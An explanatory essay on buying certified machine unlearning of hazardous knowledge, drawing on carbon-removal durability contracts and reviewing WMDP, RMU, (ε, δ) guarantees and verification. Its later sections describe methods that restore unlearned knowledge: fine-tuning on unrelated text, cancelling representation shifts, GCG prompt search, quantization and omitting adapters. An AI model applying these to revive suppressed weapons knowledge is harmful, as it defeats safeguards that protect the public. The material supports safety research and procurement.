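# Durability and Reversal Risk When Buying Certified Machine Unlearning

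## What buyers of carbon removal and of unlearning pay for

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it lacked certain data or knowledge. Researchers first applied it to personal data and later to hazardous knowledge, such as how to reconstruct a virus or attack a power grid. Buyers of unlearning will want to know how long the result lasts, much as buyers of carbon removal do. Carbon removal buyers pay for carbon dioxide to be taken out of the atmosphere and kept out, but stored carbon sometimes escapes, so they and their suppliers have developed rules for what happens when it does.

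Suppose a foundation agrees to buy a language model without hazardous virology knowledge, and pays once an outside tester certifies that the model does no better than guessing on questions about dangerous viruses. The developer then puts the model online for anyone to download. A year later, somebody trains it further on virology papers, and the knowledge returns. The certificate was accurate when it was signed. Whether the foundation got what it paid for depends on what the contract guaranteed for the following year, and on whether it made anyone responsible for acting if that guarantee failed.

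### Carbon credits and how stored carbon escapes

A carbon credit is a tradeable certificate for one metric ton of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another greenhouse gas, that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept from entering it. *Buffer Pools & Beyond* (Gupton, Kuebbing and colleagues, 2026), a white paper on how carbon markets handle losses, defines this tonnage as the difference between what happens under the project and what would have happened without it, corrected for emissions that the project moved elsewhere.

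The project developer does the physical work, such as planting or protecting a forest. A standards body publishes the measuring rules and certifies and issues the credits. It also keeps a registry, where it gives each credit a serial number and retires the credit once a buyer has used it. Some buyers need credits to comply with a law that caps or prices their emissions. Others buy voluntarily, usually to back a public claim about their climate impact. Compliance demand almost tripled in a year while voluntary demand hardly grew, according to the World Bank's *Global carbon pricing mobilizes over 100 billion for public budgets* (2025).

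Some climate measures cannot be reversed. A household that heats with low-emission electricity this winter has permanently avoided this winter's emissions. Stored carbon, however, still exists and has to be kept in place. Fire, drought, pests, storms and logging release carbon from forests. Gupton and colleagues also count carbon dioxide injected into sandstone among the stores that can leak to some degree, and they add non-ecological risks, such as a change of policy or the financial failure of the developer.

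The vocabulary of carbon removal applies to unlearning with little change. Durability is how long a result lasts and how likely it is to last that long. The durability threshold is how long a result must last to support the buyer's claim. Guaranteed durability is the period for which a named party must maintain the result or make good its loss. A reversal is the loss, after delivery, of a result the supplier achieved and the buyer paid for.

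A policy or contract sets the threshold and the guaranteed period, so buyer and seller know both when they sign. They learn how long the carbon actually stayed stored only after it escapes, and only if someone was monitoring it. Gupton and colleagues report that carbon markets rarely monitor a project after its guaranteed period ends. Similarly, the buyer of an unlearned model would not know how long the unlearning lasted if nobody re-tested the model.

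### Promising to buy what does not yet exist

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, made to give someone a reason to develop it. The usual precedent is a vaccine. Pinsent (2024), in *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, recounts how governments and philanthropists pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 through Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which was killing hundreds of thousands of people in countries too poor to pay for new treatments. By 2011 manufacturers had qualifying vaccines and large supply contracts. Pinsent credits the pledge with saving around five years and an estimated 700,000 lives, though any such estimate depends on a guess about what the manufacturers would have done without it.

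Frontier, which the payments firm Stripe owns, brought the idea to carbon removal in 2022. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey committed $925 million at the launch, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. Another $915 million in June 2026 brought the total to $1.8 billion, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Google and Anthropic, which both develop large AI models, are among the buyers that committed the new money.

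According to Frontier's *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal*, each buyer decides how much to spend per year, and Frontier pools the money, vets applicants and arranges the purchases. Early-stage companies get small prepurchases, while larger ones get offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy future tons at an agreed price if and when the supplier delivers them. Offtakes made up $254 million of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025, according to its *Annual update 2025*.

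Bebbington (2024) explains in *Publishing Frontier's offtake agreement template* that the buyer and supplier agree on a protocol, which sets the measurement requirements, and on a third-party credit issuer, who checks the tons of removed carbon against the protocol and lists them on a public registry. A ton counts as delivered only once the buyer holds both the supplier's certification and the issued credits, even if the carbon has already been removed from the air.

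Frontier has yet to receive most of the carbon removal it has bought. In October 2026, the dashboard on its *Progress* page showed $679 million contracted for 1,835,427 tons, or roughly $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5 percent, about 64,000 of them since November 2025. Frontier warns that some deliveries will probably arrive late or not at all.

The commitment addresses suppliers' doubt about whether anyone will buy, but it doesn't keep carbon stored. It is nearly enough for a vaccine fund, because clinics use the doses soon after they arrive. A carbon fund also has to consider whether the carbon will stay stored. Frontier does this first when choosing what to buy, by looking for methods that store carbon for more than 1,000 years. A fund for unlearning would also need a way to deal with durability, and its options depend on how unlearning works.

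### Weights, fine-tuning and unlearning

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Any virology knowledge the model has is stored in those weights, not in a separate file that a developer could delete. Developers specialize a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text. Many unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning, and the person who restored the knowledge in the foundation's model also used fine-tuning.

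Who can reverse unlearning depends on where the weights are. People can use a hosted model only by sending text to the developer's servers and getting text back. If the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, the fine-tuning happens on the developer's machines. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and change them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

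The formal aim of unlearning is easy to write down. A developer starts with a forget set, the data whose influence is to go, and usually a retain set, the data whose influence should stay. The ideal result is the model that the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write *p\** for the outputs of that ideal model (strictly, the probabilities it gives to each possible answer) and define unlearning as the search for

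$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where *D* measures the distance between two sets of outputs and 𝒫 contains all the outputs that the chosen method can produce. Retraining would give *p\** exactly, but at the price of a whole new training run, so unlearning methods try to get close for less.

This definition compares only current outputs, so it leaves out things that matter to a buyer. A model can satisfy it while still holding the knowledge, as long as the model never reveals that knowledge. The definition also doesn't cover how the model would behave after another week of fine-tuning.

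Ren and colleagues sort methods by this difference. Removal methods aim to eliminate the knowledge from the model, while suppression methods accept that it may remain as long as the model acts as if it were gone. The survey also reviews findings that many methods meant for removal behave like suppression in practice. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may demand removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Relying on suppression seems reasonable for a hosted model, whose users get only its outputs, but much less so for an open-weight model, whose users also have any knowledge left in the weights.

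### WMDP and RMU

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test and the method behind nearly every number in the debate about hazardous knowledge. The test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so a model that guesses scores about 25 percent. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

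The questions are a proxy because publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would itself help attackers. They cover precursors, neighbors and components of the dangerous material, and the team removed anything sensitive or subject to export control. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker, but they don't draw the opposite conclusion from a high score, since the model may still be unable to combine what it knows.

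The method is RMU, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, the model's internal representation of that token, and later layers work from what earlier ones hand on. RMU picks one fairly early layer and draws a random direction **u**, which stays fixed from then on. It then fine-tunes the model to make two quantities small at once:

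$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here *M* is the representation at the chosen layer, in either the model being trained or a frozen copy of the original, and *L_f* and *L_r* are the numbers of tokens in the hazardous and harmless texts. The forget term pushes the representation of hazardous text toward the random direction, scaled by *c*, so the later layers can extract little from it. The retain term keeps the representation of harmless text where it was. RMU minimizes the forget term plus *α* times the retain term, and it changes the weights of only three layers.

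Li and colleagues built the biology forget set from the research papers behind the test questions, without using the questions themselves. Their retain set was Wikipedia text. They had also collected ordinary biology text for this, but RMU worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. Similar text could teach the model what it had just unlearned, so durability is already a problem during the unlearning process.

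The table gives accuracy in percent before and after RMU for three models that were among the best open ones of their size in early 2024. MMLU is a broad exam of general knowledge, and a good method should lower the model's score on it only slightly.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
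| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The drop is large. Among the three older methods tested on Zephyr-7B, the lowest biology score was 43.8, and that method reduced the MMLU score to 51.2. However, after RMU the model also did far worse on the ordinary virology questions in MMLU, which the foundation in the opening example would notice. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a more general difficulty in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. Much of this knowledge has both good and bad uses, and a model may combine pieces that look harmless individually into something harmful.

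Li and colleagues also attacked their own result in two ways. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the right answers off the model's internal representations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. They then ran GCG, an automated search for strings of text that make a model comply. GCG made the original Yi-34B comply in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one graphics processor. The GCG experiment used only one question from each of the two subjects, too few to measure how well the unlearning resists such attacks in general. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which alters three layers, may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and Ren and colleagues class it as suppression. Neither attack changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning does, which makes it a harder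 test, and it is the one that matters for the foundation.

RMU is still a common point of comparison. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), for example, builds on it and treats WMDP as the specialized standard for hazardous knowledge.

### Who would sign the contract

A contract for certified unlearning would have four roles. The funder could be a foundation, a government or a company that wants to use the model. The model's developer controls the weights and decides who gets them. The supplier of the unlearning method, which might be an outside firm or a team within the developer, alters the weights. The tester measures the result and signs the certificate, much as the credit issuer does in a Frontier purchase.

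The funder would be more like a voluntary carbon buyer than a compliance buyer. The legal duties that Ren and colleagues survey mostly concern privacy and copyright, so they give nobody an obvious reason to pay for a model that lacks virology knowledge.

The comparison with carbon removal is weakest on the supply side. A carbon project developer typically does the work and then keeps managing the site. An unlearning supplier may finish and leave while the model developer keeps the weights and may later fine-tune the model for an unrelated reason. After an open-weight release, strangers have the weights too. A supplier who guaranteed durability would therefore be responsible for the actions of other people, some of whom nobody can identify.

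Li and colleagues suggest that developers of hosted models serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users such as virologists. This is sensible, but the original still exists, so the funder relies on the developer's control over access as much as on the unlearning.

No contract or advance commitment to buy certified unlearning appears to be public as of October 2026, though a private agreement could exist. The closest public example is a June 2024 comment under Pinsent's post. The commenter mentions a group that was considering an advance market commitment for "AI Safety" credits and asks for collaborators, but doesn't specify a product, price or test. For now, anyone drafting a contract for certified unlearning has to reason from carbon agreements and experiments with unlearned models.

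## What a certificate of unlearning can state

The foundation in the opening example paid based on a test score. Most researchers who write about "certified unlearning" mean a mathematical proof, and others mean evidence about how the developer trained the model. A buyer whose contract specified only "certified unlearning" could receive any of the three.

A mathematical guarantee proves that the unlearning procedure produces models close to those the developer would have got by training without the forget set. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) uses "certified" only for this closeness, and explicitly not for passing an audit. A passed test measures what one model does. An attested process is evidence of what the developer did, such as keeping certain documents out of the training data.

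A passed test can support a statistical limit on how often the model would fail. Suppose a tester draws 500 prompts at random from a large collection of dangerous requests, and the model gives no useful answer to any of them. The tester can then state with 99 percent confidence that the model would give useful answers to fewer than 0.92 percent of the collection, since a worse model would have less than a 1 percent chance of giving no useful answers to all 500. This limit applies only to that collection and that version of the model.

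The bound also gets looser if software judges the answers, because the software makes mistakes. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for image generators. In its worked example, on violent and unsafe images, the judging errors and statistical margins add up to 0.311, so a tester who saw no failures could certify only that the model fails at most 31.1 percent of the time.

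### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Training is partly random, and some unlearning methods add more randomness, so the same procedure run on the same data can end in many different models. The mathematical guarantee compares how likely those models are. Let *D* be the training data, *D_f* the forget set, *A* the training procedure and *U* the unlearning procedure. *Ā* is a reference procedure that never sees the forget set. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, build on earlier definitions to require that, for any set *O* of possible models,

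$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in O] + \delta$$

$$\Pr[\bar{A}(D \setminus D_f) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in O] + \delta$$

The form comes from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result reveals about any one person's data. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

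*O* could be the set of all models that score above 40 percent on some virology test. If ε = 0.1, δ = 0.00001, and the reference procedure produces such a model 5 percent of the time, then unlearning produces one at most 1.105 × 5% + 0.001%, or about 5.53 percent, of the time. The second inequality sets a minimum of about 4.52 percent. With ε = 1 the maximum would be 13.6 percent, and with ε = 3 it would be above 100 percent, which is no limit. A contract that asked for (ε, δ)-certified unlearning without giving values for ε and δ would therefore be close to meaningless.

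Retraining from scratch without the forget set achieves ε = δ = 0. Koloskova and colleagues try to get near this more cheaply with noisy fine-tuning. They first shrink the model's weights if their overall size exceeds a limit *C₀*, and then fine-tune on the retained data for *T* steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \gamma\left(\Pi_{C_1}(g_t) + \lambda x_t\right) + \xi_{t+1}$$

Here *x_t* is the list of weights after *t* steps, and *g_t* is the gradient, which determines the direction of an ordinary training step. Π cuts the gradient down to a length of at most *C₁*, γ sets the step size, λ pulls the weights toward zero, and ξ is random noise. Now imagine a second run that starts from a model trained without the forget set. The two limits cap how far apart the runs can start and how far they can drift, and the noise hides the difference that remains. With λ = 0, the variance of the noise has to be

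$$\sigma^2 = \frac{9\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 T}\,(C_0 + C_1\gamma T)^2$$

so halving ε quadruples it. That second run is also the reference that Koloskova and colleagues mainly use, which means that the reference model gets the same noise as the unlearned one. As Dolgova and Stich point out, the guarantee doesn't imply that either model is any good. Enough noise to ruin both would satisfy it.

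### Which guarantees last

Later processing that does not use the forget set cannot weaken an (ε, δ) guarantee, because the two inequalities would still hold if the developer processed the reference model in the same way. The developer could therefore compress the model or fine-tune it for customer service without a new proof.

Relearning from new material also counts as later processing. If an outsider fine-tunes the unlearned model on new virology papers, the chance of reaching any given score is at most e^ε times the chance when starting from the reference model, plus δ. With a small ε, the removed data gives the outsider almost no advantage. Passing a test doesn't provide this assurance, and researchers have already recovered hazardous biology knowledge from an unlearned model.

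However, the reference model can learn virology too. Once the stranger has finished, both models have learned it and the inequalities still hold, but the foundation no longer has what it paid for. In carbon removal terms, the guarantee about the data is permanent, but the removal of the capability could be reversed the day after release.

Other mathematical certificates expire much sooner. Proofs use exact numbers, but computers round, and the rounding errors build up over successive deletions. In *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore certify the file that the developer is about to release, for example by proving that its weights lie within a stated distance of those that exact retraining would give. If a repair or re-encoding changes the file, the new file needs its own certificate. A buyer should ask whether a proof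 covers the procedure or the file, since only a proof about the procedure still applies after the developer's next update.

### Removing data and removing a capability

The foundation wants a model that cannot help with dangerous virology, but a forget set is a list of documents. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, points out that unlearning, by definition, removes a capability only to the extent that a model retrained without the forget set would lack it.

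The second inequality makes this worse for the buyer. Suppose the textbooks left in the training data are enough for the reference procedure to produce a model that passes a virology test in 90 percent of runs. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the proof would guarantee that the unlearning procedure also produces a passing model in at least 81 percent of runs, so the capability would usually survive.

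*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing data and suppressing outputs are different aims, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. Even if a supplier removes every document on the list, the model can still reconstruct the missing material from what it learned from the remaining data. The paper's clearest example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licenses. It can still produce something very like Mickey Mouse, because its training data included people's holiday photographs from Disney World.

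Their safety example is chemistry. High school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but nobody would want a general model without it. So the buyer either draws the forget set narrowly and leaves in the knowledge needed to derive the formulas, or draws it widely and damages the model. Users can also paste the missing information into a prompt and have the model reason about it. What a user can do with an answer also depends on what that user already knows, which no change to the weights can control.

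Removing data therefore cannot guarantee that a model lacks a capability. How much a particular model would infer has to be tested, and probably varies by topic. Bogen and colleagues accept that developers may be able to remove some specific data, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. Unlearning should work better when the forget set consists of facts that are hard to derive than when it is meant to cover a whole field, though models that reason better will presumably derive more.

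Bogen and colleagues think that suppression is often what people want, and that judges and regulators should ask for reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. The developer of a hosted model can also filter its inputs and outputs, but an open-weight model has no such filters unless the people who deploy it add them.

### How far the proofs reach

Proofs are easiest when the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is convex. A convex loss is shaped like a single bowl, so we can estimate where retraining would have ended. The loss of a large neural network has many valleys. Unlike earlier certified methods, the method from Koloskova and colleagues requires no assumption about the loss's shape. Ren and colleagues describe noisy fine-tuning as the usual approach for large neural networks, alongside methods that estimate the retrained model by calculating a correction to the weights.

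Noisy fine-tuning reduces a model's accuracy. Dolgova and Stich applied the standard method to ViT-Tiny, a small image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a collection of pictures in ten categories. Accuracy fell from 88 percent to below 20 percent (guessing would score 10 percent), and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. The method adds noise to every weight at every step, so the overall size of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. With the same noise per weight, the overall noise would be about 32 times as large in a model with a thousand times as many weights.

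Dolgova and Stich limit the damage by adding noise to one block of weights at a time. They also set the amount of noise using an estimate of how far the original model is from a retrained one, instead of assuming the largest possible distance. This works much better on CIFAR-10 and MNIST (handwritten digits), but the guarantee now depends on that estimate. They say certified unlearning is still hard to scale to very large models.

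They also argue that worst-case proofs are problematic because such a proof has to hold for any starting weights, including random ones. If a short run of noisy fine-tuning reliably turned a trained model into a good unlearned one, the same run would have to turn random weights into a model almost as good, and long training runs would be unnecessary. The argument does not rule out proofs that use information about how the model was trained, which is why Dolgova and Stich estimate the distance.

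Most of the other recent results need stronger assumptions or cover less of the model:

- Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, let a supplier work with substitute data, which would help an outside firm that never had the original. They assume a strongly convex loss (a bowl that curves upward everywhere) and a known statistical distance between the two datasets, and they cover only classifiers.
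- Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, adjust the noise to the item being deleted, and find that the amount needed varies about tenfold between items. Their experiments use a simple linear model on top of a frozen image model.
- Zhao and colleagues work with representations from a frozen 3-billion-parameter model, but certify only a small linear layer on top. Any hazardous knowledge in the frozen part would stay where it was.

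Noisy fine-tuning is hard to apply to language models in practice because it runs on the retained data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) describes revisiting even a small fraction of that data as prohibitive for current models.

A contract for hazardous knowledge would probably also involve several deletions, as testers find gaps in the forget set. After a series of deletions, the model is usually compared with one retrained without any of the data deleted so far. Under that standard, either the noise or the computation has to grow with each request. In a second paper, *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), Benarroch, Atif and Cappé instead compare each release with a run in which only the latest group of deleted data was never present. The loss of performance then stays bounded however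 many requests arrive, and earlier certificates remain valid through later updates.

The proof of the performance result covers smooth, strongly convex losses, and the method was tested on logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. The owner must also withdraw each old release, which is impossible with an open-weight model. The deletion requests must not depend on one another or on the released models. A buyer who extends the forget set because a re-test went badly would break that condition.

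Continued training does not weaken an existing (ε, δ) guarantee, but it complicates later removal requests because the newer training has built on the data to be removed. Hu, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma*, extend the definition to models trained on one task after another. They say that no earlier certified method could handle both a series of requests and limited access to old data. Their proofs allow non-convex losses but assume that the curvature of the loss stays within limits in the region that training passes through. They also find that training a model to keep old skills can make old data harder to remove.

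### Whether an outsider can check

An (ε, δ) guarantee describes a procedure, and a tester who has only one file of weights cannot tell which procedure produced it. To measure directly how close unlearning comes to retraining, the tester would have to run both many times and compare the results. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, call this computationally infeasible for large-scale applications. Researchers instead use substitutes, such as accuracy scores or attacks that try to detect whether a given document was in the training data.

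These substitutes are less reliable when the supplier has a reason to cheat, for example because payment depends on the result. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, considers a dishonest provider who controls the whole training process and can alter the logs or fine-tune the model to pass the checks. Working with image classifiers, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, 2026) found that output tests alone do not establish removal and that checks on internal representations did better.

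Another option is to check the developer's work. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to show that a computation ran correctly without revealing its inputs. The data owners first fix the contents of their datasets with a kind of digital seal. The trainer then retrains on those datasets without the deleted items and proves it has done so. *TrustErase* (2026) instead relies on a verification authority, which carries out the initial training and later checks the structure and behavior of the model that the provider serves.

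Both schemes depend on arrangements made before or during the original training, so neither could easily be added to an existing language model. A proof of retraining also covers only the items on the list. If another dataset contained a copy of the same virology paper, the proof would be valid even though the model had still learned from the paper.

### What could be certified for a language model today

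None of these results gives a useful (ε, δ) guarantee for all the weights of a large language model at less than the cost of retraining. A developer who leaves the documents out from the start meets the definition exactly. For a new model, the strongest available statement about data is therefore an attestation that the developer followed this process, backed by training records that an auditor can inspect. This approach requires a full training run and covers only the documents that the developer identified.

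For a model that already exists, the realistic option is a test certificate. The tester would name the exact file, the date, the questions and the attacks used, and give an upper bound on the failure rate with a stated level of confidence. The developer could add a signed account of the forget set and the unlearning method, which the buyer would have to take partly on trust. This certificate would cover a capability, which is closer to what the foundation wants than a guarantee about documents. But it would apply only to the file the tester examined. Anyone who fine-tuned the model, including its developer, would have a new, uncertified file.

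## How knowledge returns after a trained model is unlearned

The stranger who fine-tuned the foundation's model on virology papers may have taught it the answers, as the papers could teach any model, or may have only made accessible again answers that were still in the weights. If the model had to learn the answers from the papers, an attacker has to find the dangerous material and pay for enough training to teach it. If the answers were still in the weights, a little training on related material may be enough. The difference also affects whether the supplier delivered what the foundation paid for.

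### The held-out relearning test

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to tell these cases apart. They start from a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If the true year had been different, the original model's weights would have been slightly different too. Unlearning has removed the fact only if the unlearned weights would be the same either way, apart from the randomness of training. With *Y* as the answer, *θ* as the original weights and *U* as the unlearning procedure, the condition is

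$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can measure this directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximate it in four steps:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, and split them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*.
2. Unlearn both groups.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on *T* only.
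4. Test it on *V*.

Step 3 cannot teach the model the facts in *V*, because the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another. If the model now answers questions about *V* correctly, the answers must have come from its weights. The test works because unlearning usually hides both groups in the same way, so training that uncovers *T* tends to uncover *V* too.

Deeb and Roger checked the reasoning with invented birthdays of invented people. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays and trained it on all but one group. It scored at most 31.2 percent on the remaining group, when guessing would give about 25 percent. The original WMDP questions don't meet the independence condition, since some rely on the same information and others test skills, so they made a filtered version, WMDP-Deduped. They also used the dates of twentieth-century events, and groups of MMLU subjects that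 have little in common.

They tried three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The methods were RMU, gradient difference, which reverses ordinary training on the forget set while continuing it on the retain set, and a third that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, unlearning reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent. After fine-tuning on *T*, the unlearned models' scores on *V* were at least 88 percent of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. This held for all three methods on facts learned in pretraining, the model's initial training on a large body of text.

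Gradient difference left most of the knowledge in place, even though Ren and colleagues class gradient-based methods as attempts at removal, so a supplier's stated aim is a poor guide to what its method does. Damaging the model more didn't help either. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent, accuracy on the held-out dates was still high after fine-tuning.

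The results differed for facts the model had learned through fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the invented birthdays and then unlearned them, the ratio fell below 35 percent, which is close to guessing, for two of the three methods, but stayed high for RMU. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, but they tested only one such dataset. A supplier who demonstrates a method on facts it has just taught the model may therefore overstate how well the method works on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

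High recovery on *V* shows that the knowledge stayed in the weights, but low recovery does not prove it is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, so that recovering some would not help recover the rest. To test a harder case, Deeb and Roger trained a model to hide certain birthdays while still answering questions about others. Fine-tuning quickly raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35 to 83 percent. They say it is unclear how well this artificial example represents real unlearning.

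The test also needs independent facts, so it doesn't work for a skill such as coding, where learning one part helps with the next. The foundation would also want to know about skills, for example whether the model can help someone troubleshoot an experiment.

### Measuring the recovered share

The 88 percent figure is a ratio of two accuracies, which makes it awkward to use in a contract. If the original model scored 60 percent and the unlearned one scored 25 percent by guessing, the ratio would be 42 percent even though no knowledge had returned.

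The recovered share measures only what unlearning took away:

$$R = \frac{A_{\text{relearned}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here *A* is accuracy on the same questions at each stage. A share of zero means nothing came back, and 100 percent means everything did.

### Recovery from unrelated text

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) showed that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge even when the data contains no hazardous material. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had published scored 29.9 percent on WMDP biology, down from 64.4 percent before unlearning. Fine-tuning it on ten examples from a retain set, which by definition doesn't overlap with the forget set, raised the score to 61.6 percent, recovering 92 percent of the loss.

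NPO, an unlearning method that treats the forget set as examples of answers to avoid, did better, with a recovered share of 66 percent. For comparison, Łucki and colleagues also trained a version of the model to refuse hazardous questions, and its recovered share was 80 percent. On this measure, RMU was easier to undo than refusal training. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully.

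A customer could therefore restore the knowledge by accident. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Fan and colleagues in which fine-tuning for harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. A hospital that fine-tuned the foundation's model for its own paperwork might undo the unlearning too, and would have no reason to check.

Łucki and colleagues also recovered knowledge without changing any weights. They compared the internal representations of the original and unlearned models to find how unlearning had shifted them, then canceled the shift while the model ran. Accuracy for the RMU model returned to 64.7 percent, so in this case essentially all the knowledge was still in the model. They also revised GCG, the automated prompt search that had failed against RMU in Li and colleagues' tests. The new version found strings that raised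 accuracy to 53.9 percent when placed at the start of a prompt. Finding the strings required access to the weights, but using them requires only the ability to send prompts, so a hosted model could be vulnerable if similar weights are public.

More recent reviews have not overturned these findings. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) review research up to mid-2026, mainly on gradient-based methods. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. They also say that standard tests, including WMDP, measure whether a model suppresses knowledge in normal use but cannot certify that the removal withstands relearning.

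Che and colleagues compared a wider range of methods in 2024. Łucki and colleagues report that Che's team ran a series of ready-made attacks on eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all of them vulnerable to varying degrees. Buyers can at least use these differences to rank suppliers, and TamperBench has since provided a common way to make such comparisons.

### Recovery through ordinary handling

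Developers and users often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Xiao and colleagues list quantization among the routine operations that can revive unlearned knowledge. A plausible reason is that unlearning changes many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.431 to 0.438, and quantization rounds to one decimal place, both values become 0.4 and the change is lost. Many people who run open-weight models on their own computers use quantized copies, which a certificate for the full-precision file would not cover. Quantization remains an open problem for newer methods, including the one by Xiao and colleagues, who leave it to future work.

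The way a developer packages the unlearning can also make it easy to undo. In *BLADE* (2026), Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee put the unlearning into adapters, small sets of extra weights that sit alongside the original ones. They list easy reversal of mistakes as a benefit, since switching off the adapters leaves the original model intact. But if a developer released the adapters as separate files, anyone could reverse the unlearning by leaving them out. A buyer would want the developer to merge the adapters into the weights before release and to keep the original model private.

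Buyers should also ask what a supplier means by "robust." The abstract of *BLADE* uses the word for a model that stays usable when the forget set is four times larger, or when the developer unlearns four times in a row. Neither result shows how the model would respond to relearning.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning withstand fine-tuning. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), starts with a model that already has a safeguard. It then repeatedly simulates fine-tuning attacks, measures how well the safeguard survives, and adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will be less effective. The training also preserves the model's harmless abilities.

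The training objective made a large difference. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, the model produced very large errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker soon recovered. When they instead made the model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, the simulated attack eventually failed throughout.

"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of them not used in training, and reported resistance to hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. The paper assumed that the attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the cost of training the model from scratch, since an attacker who could spend that much could train a model without safeguards. That is a sensible upper limit for any guarantee about an open-weight model.

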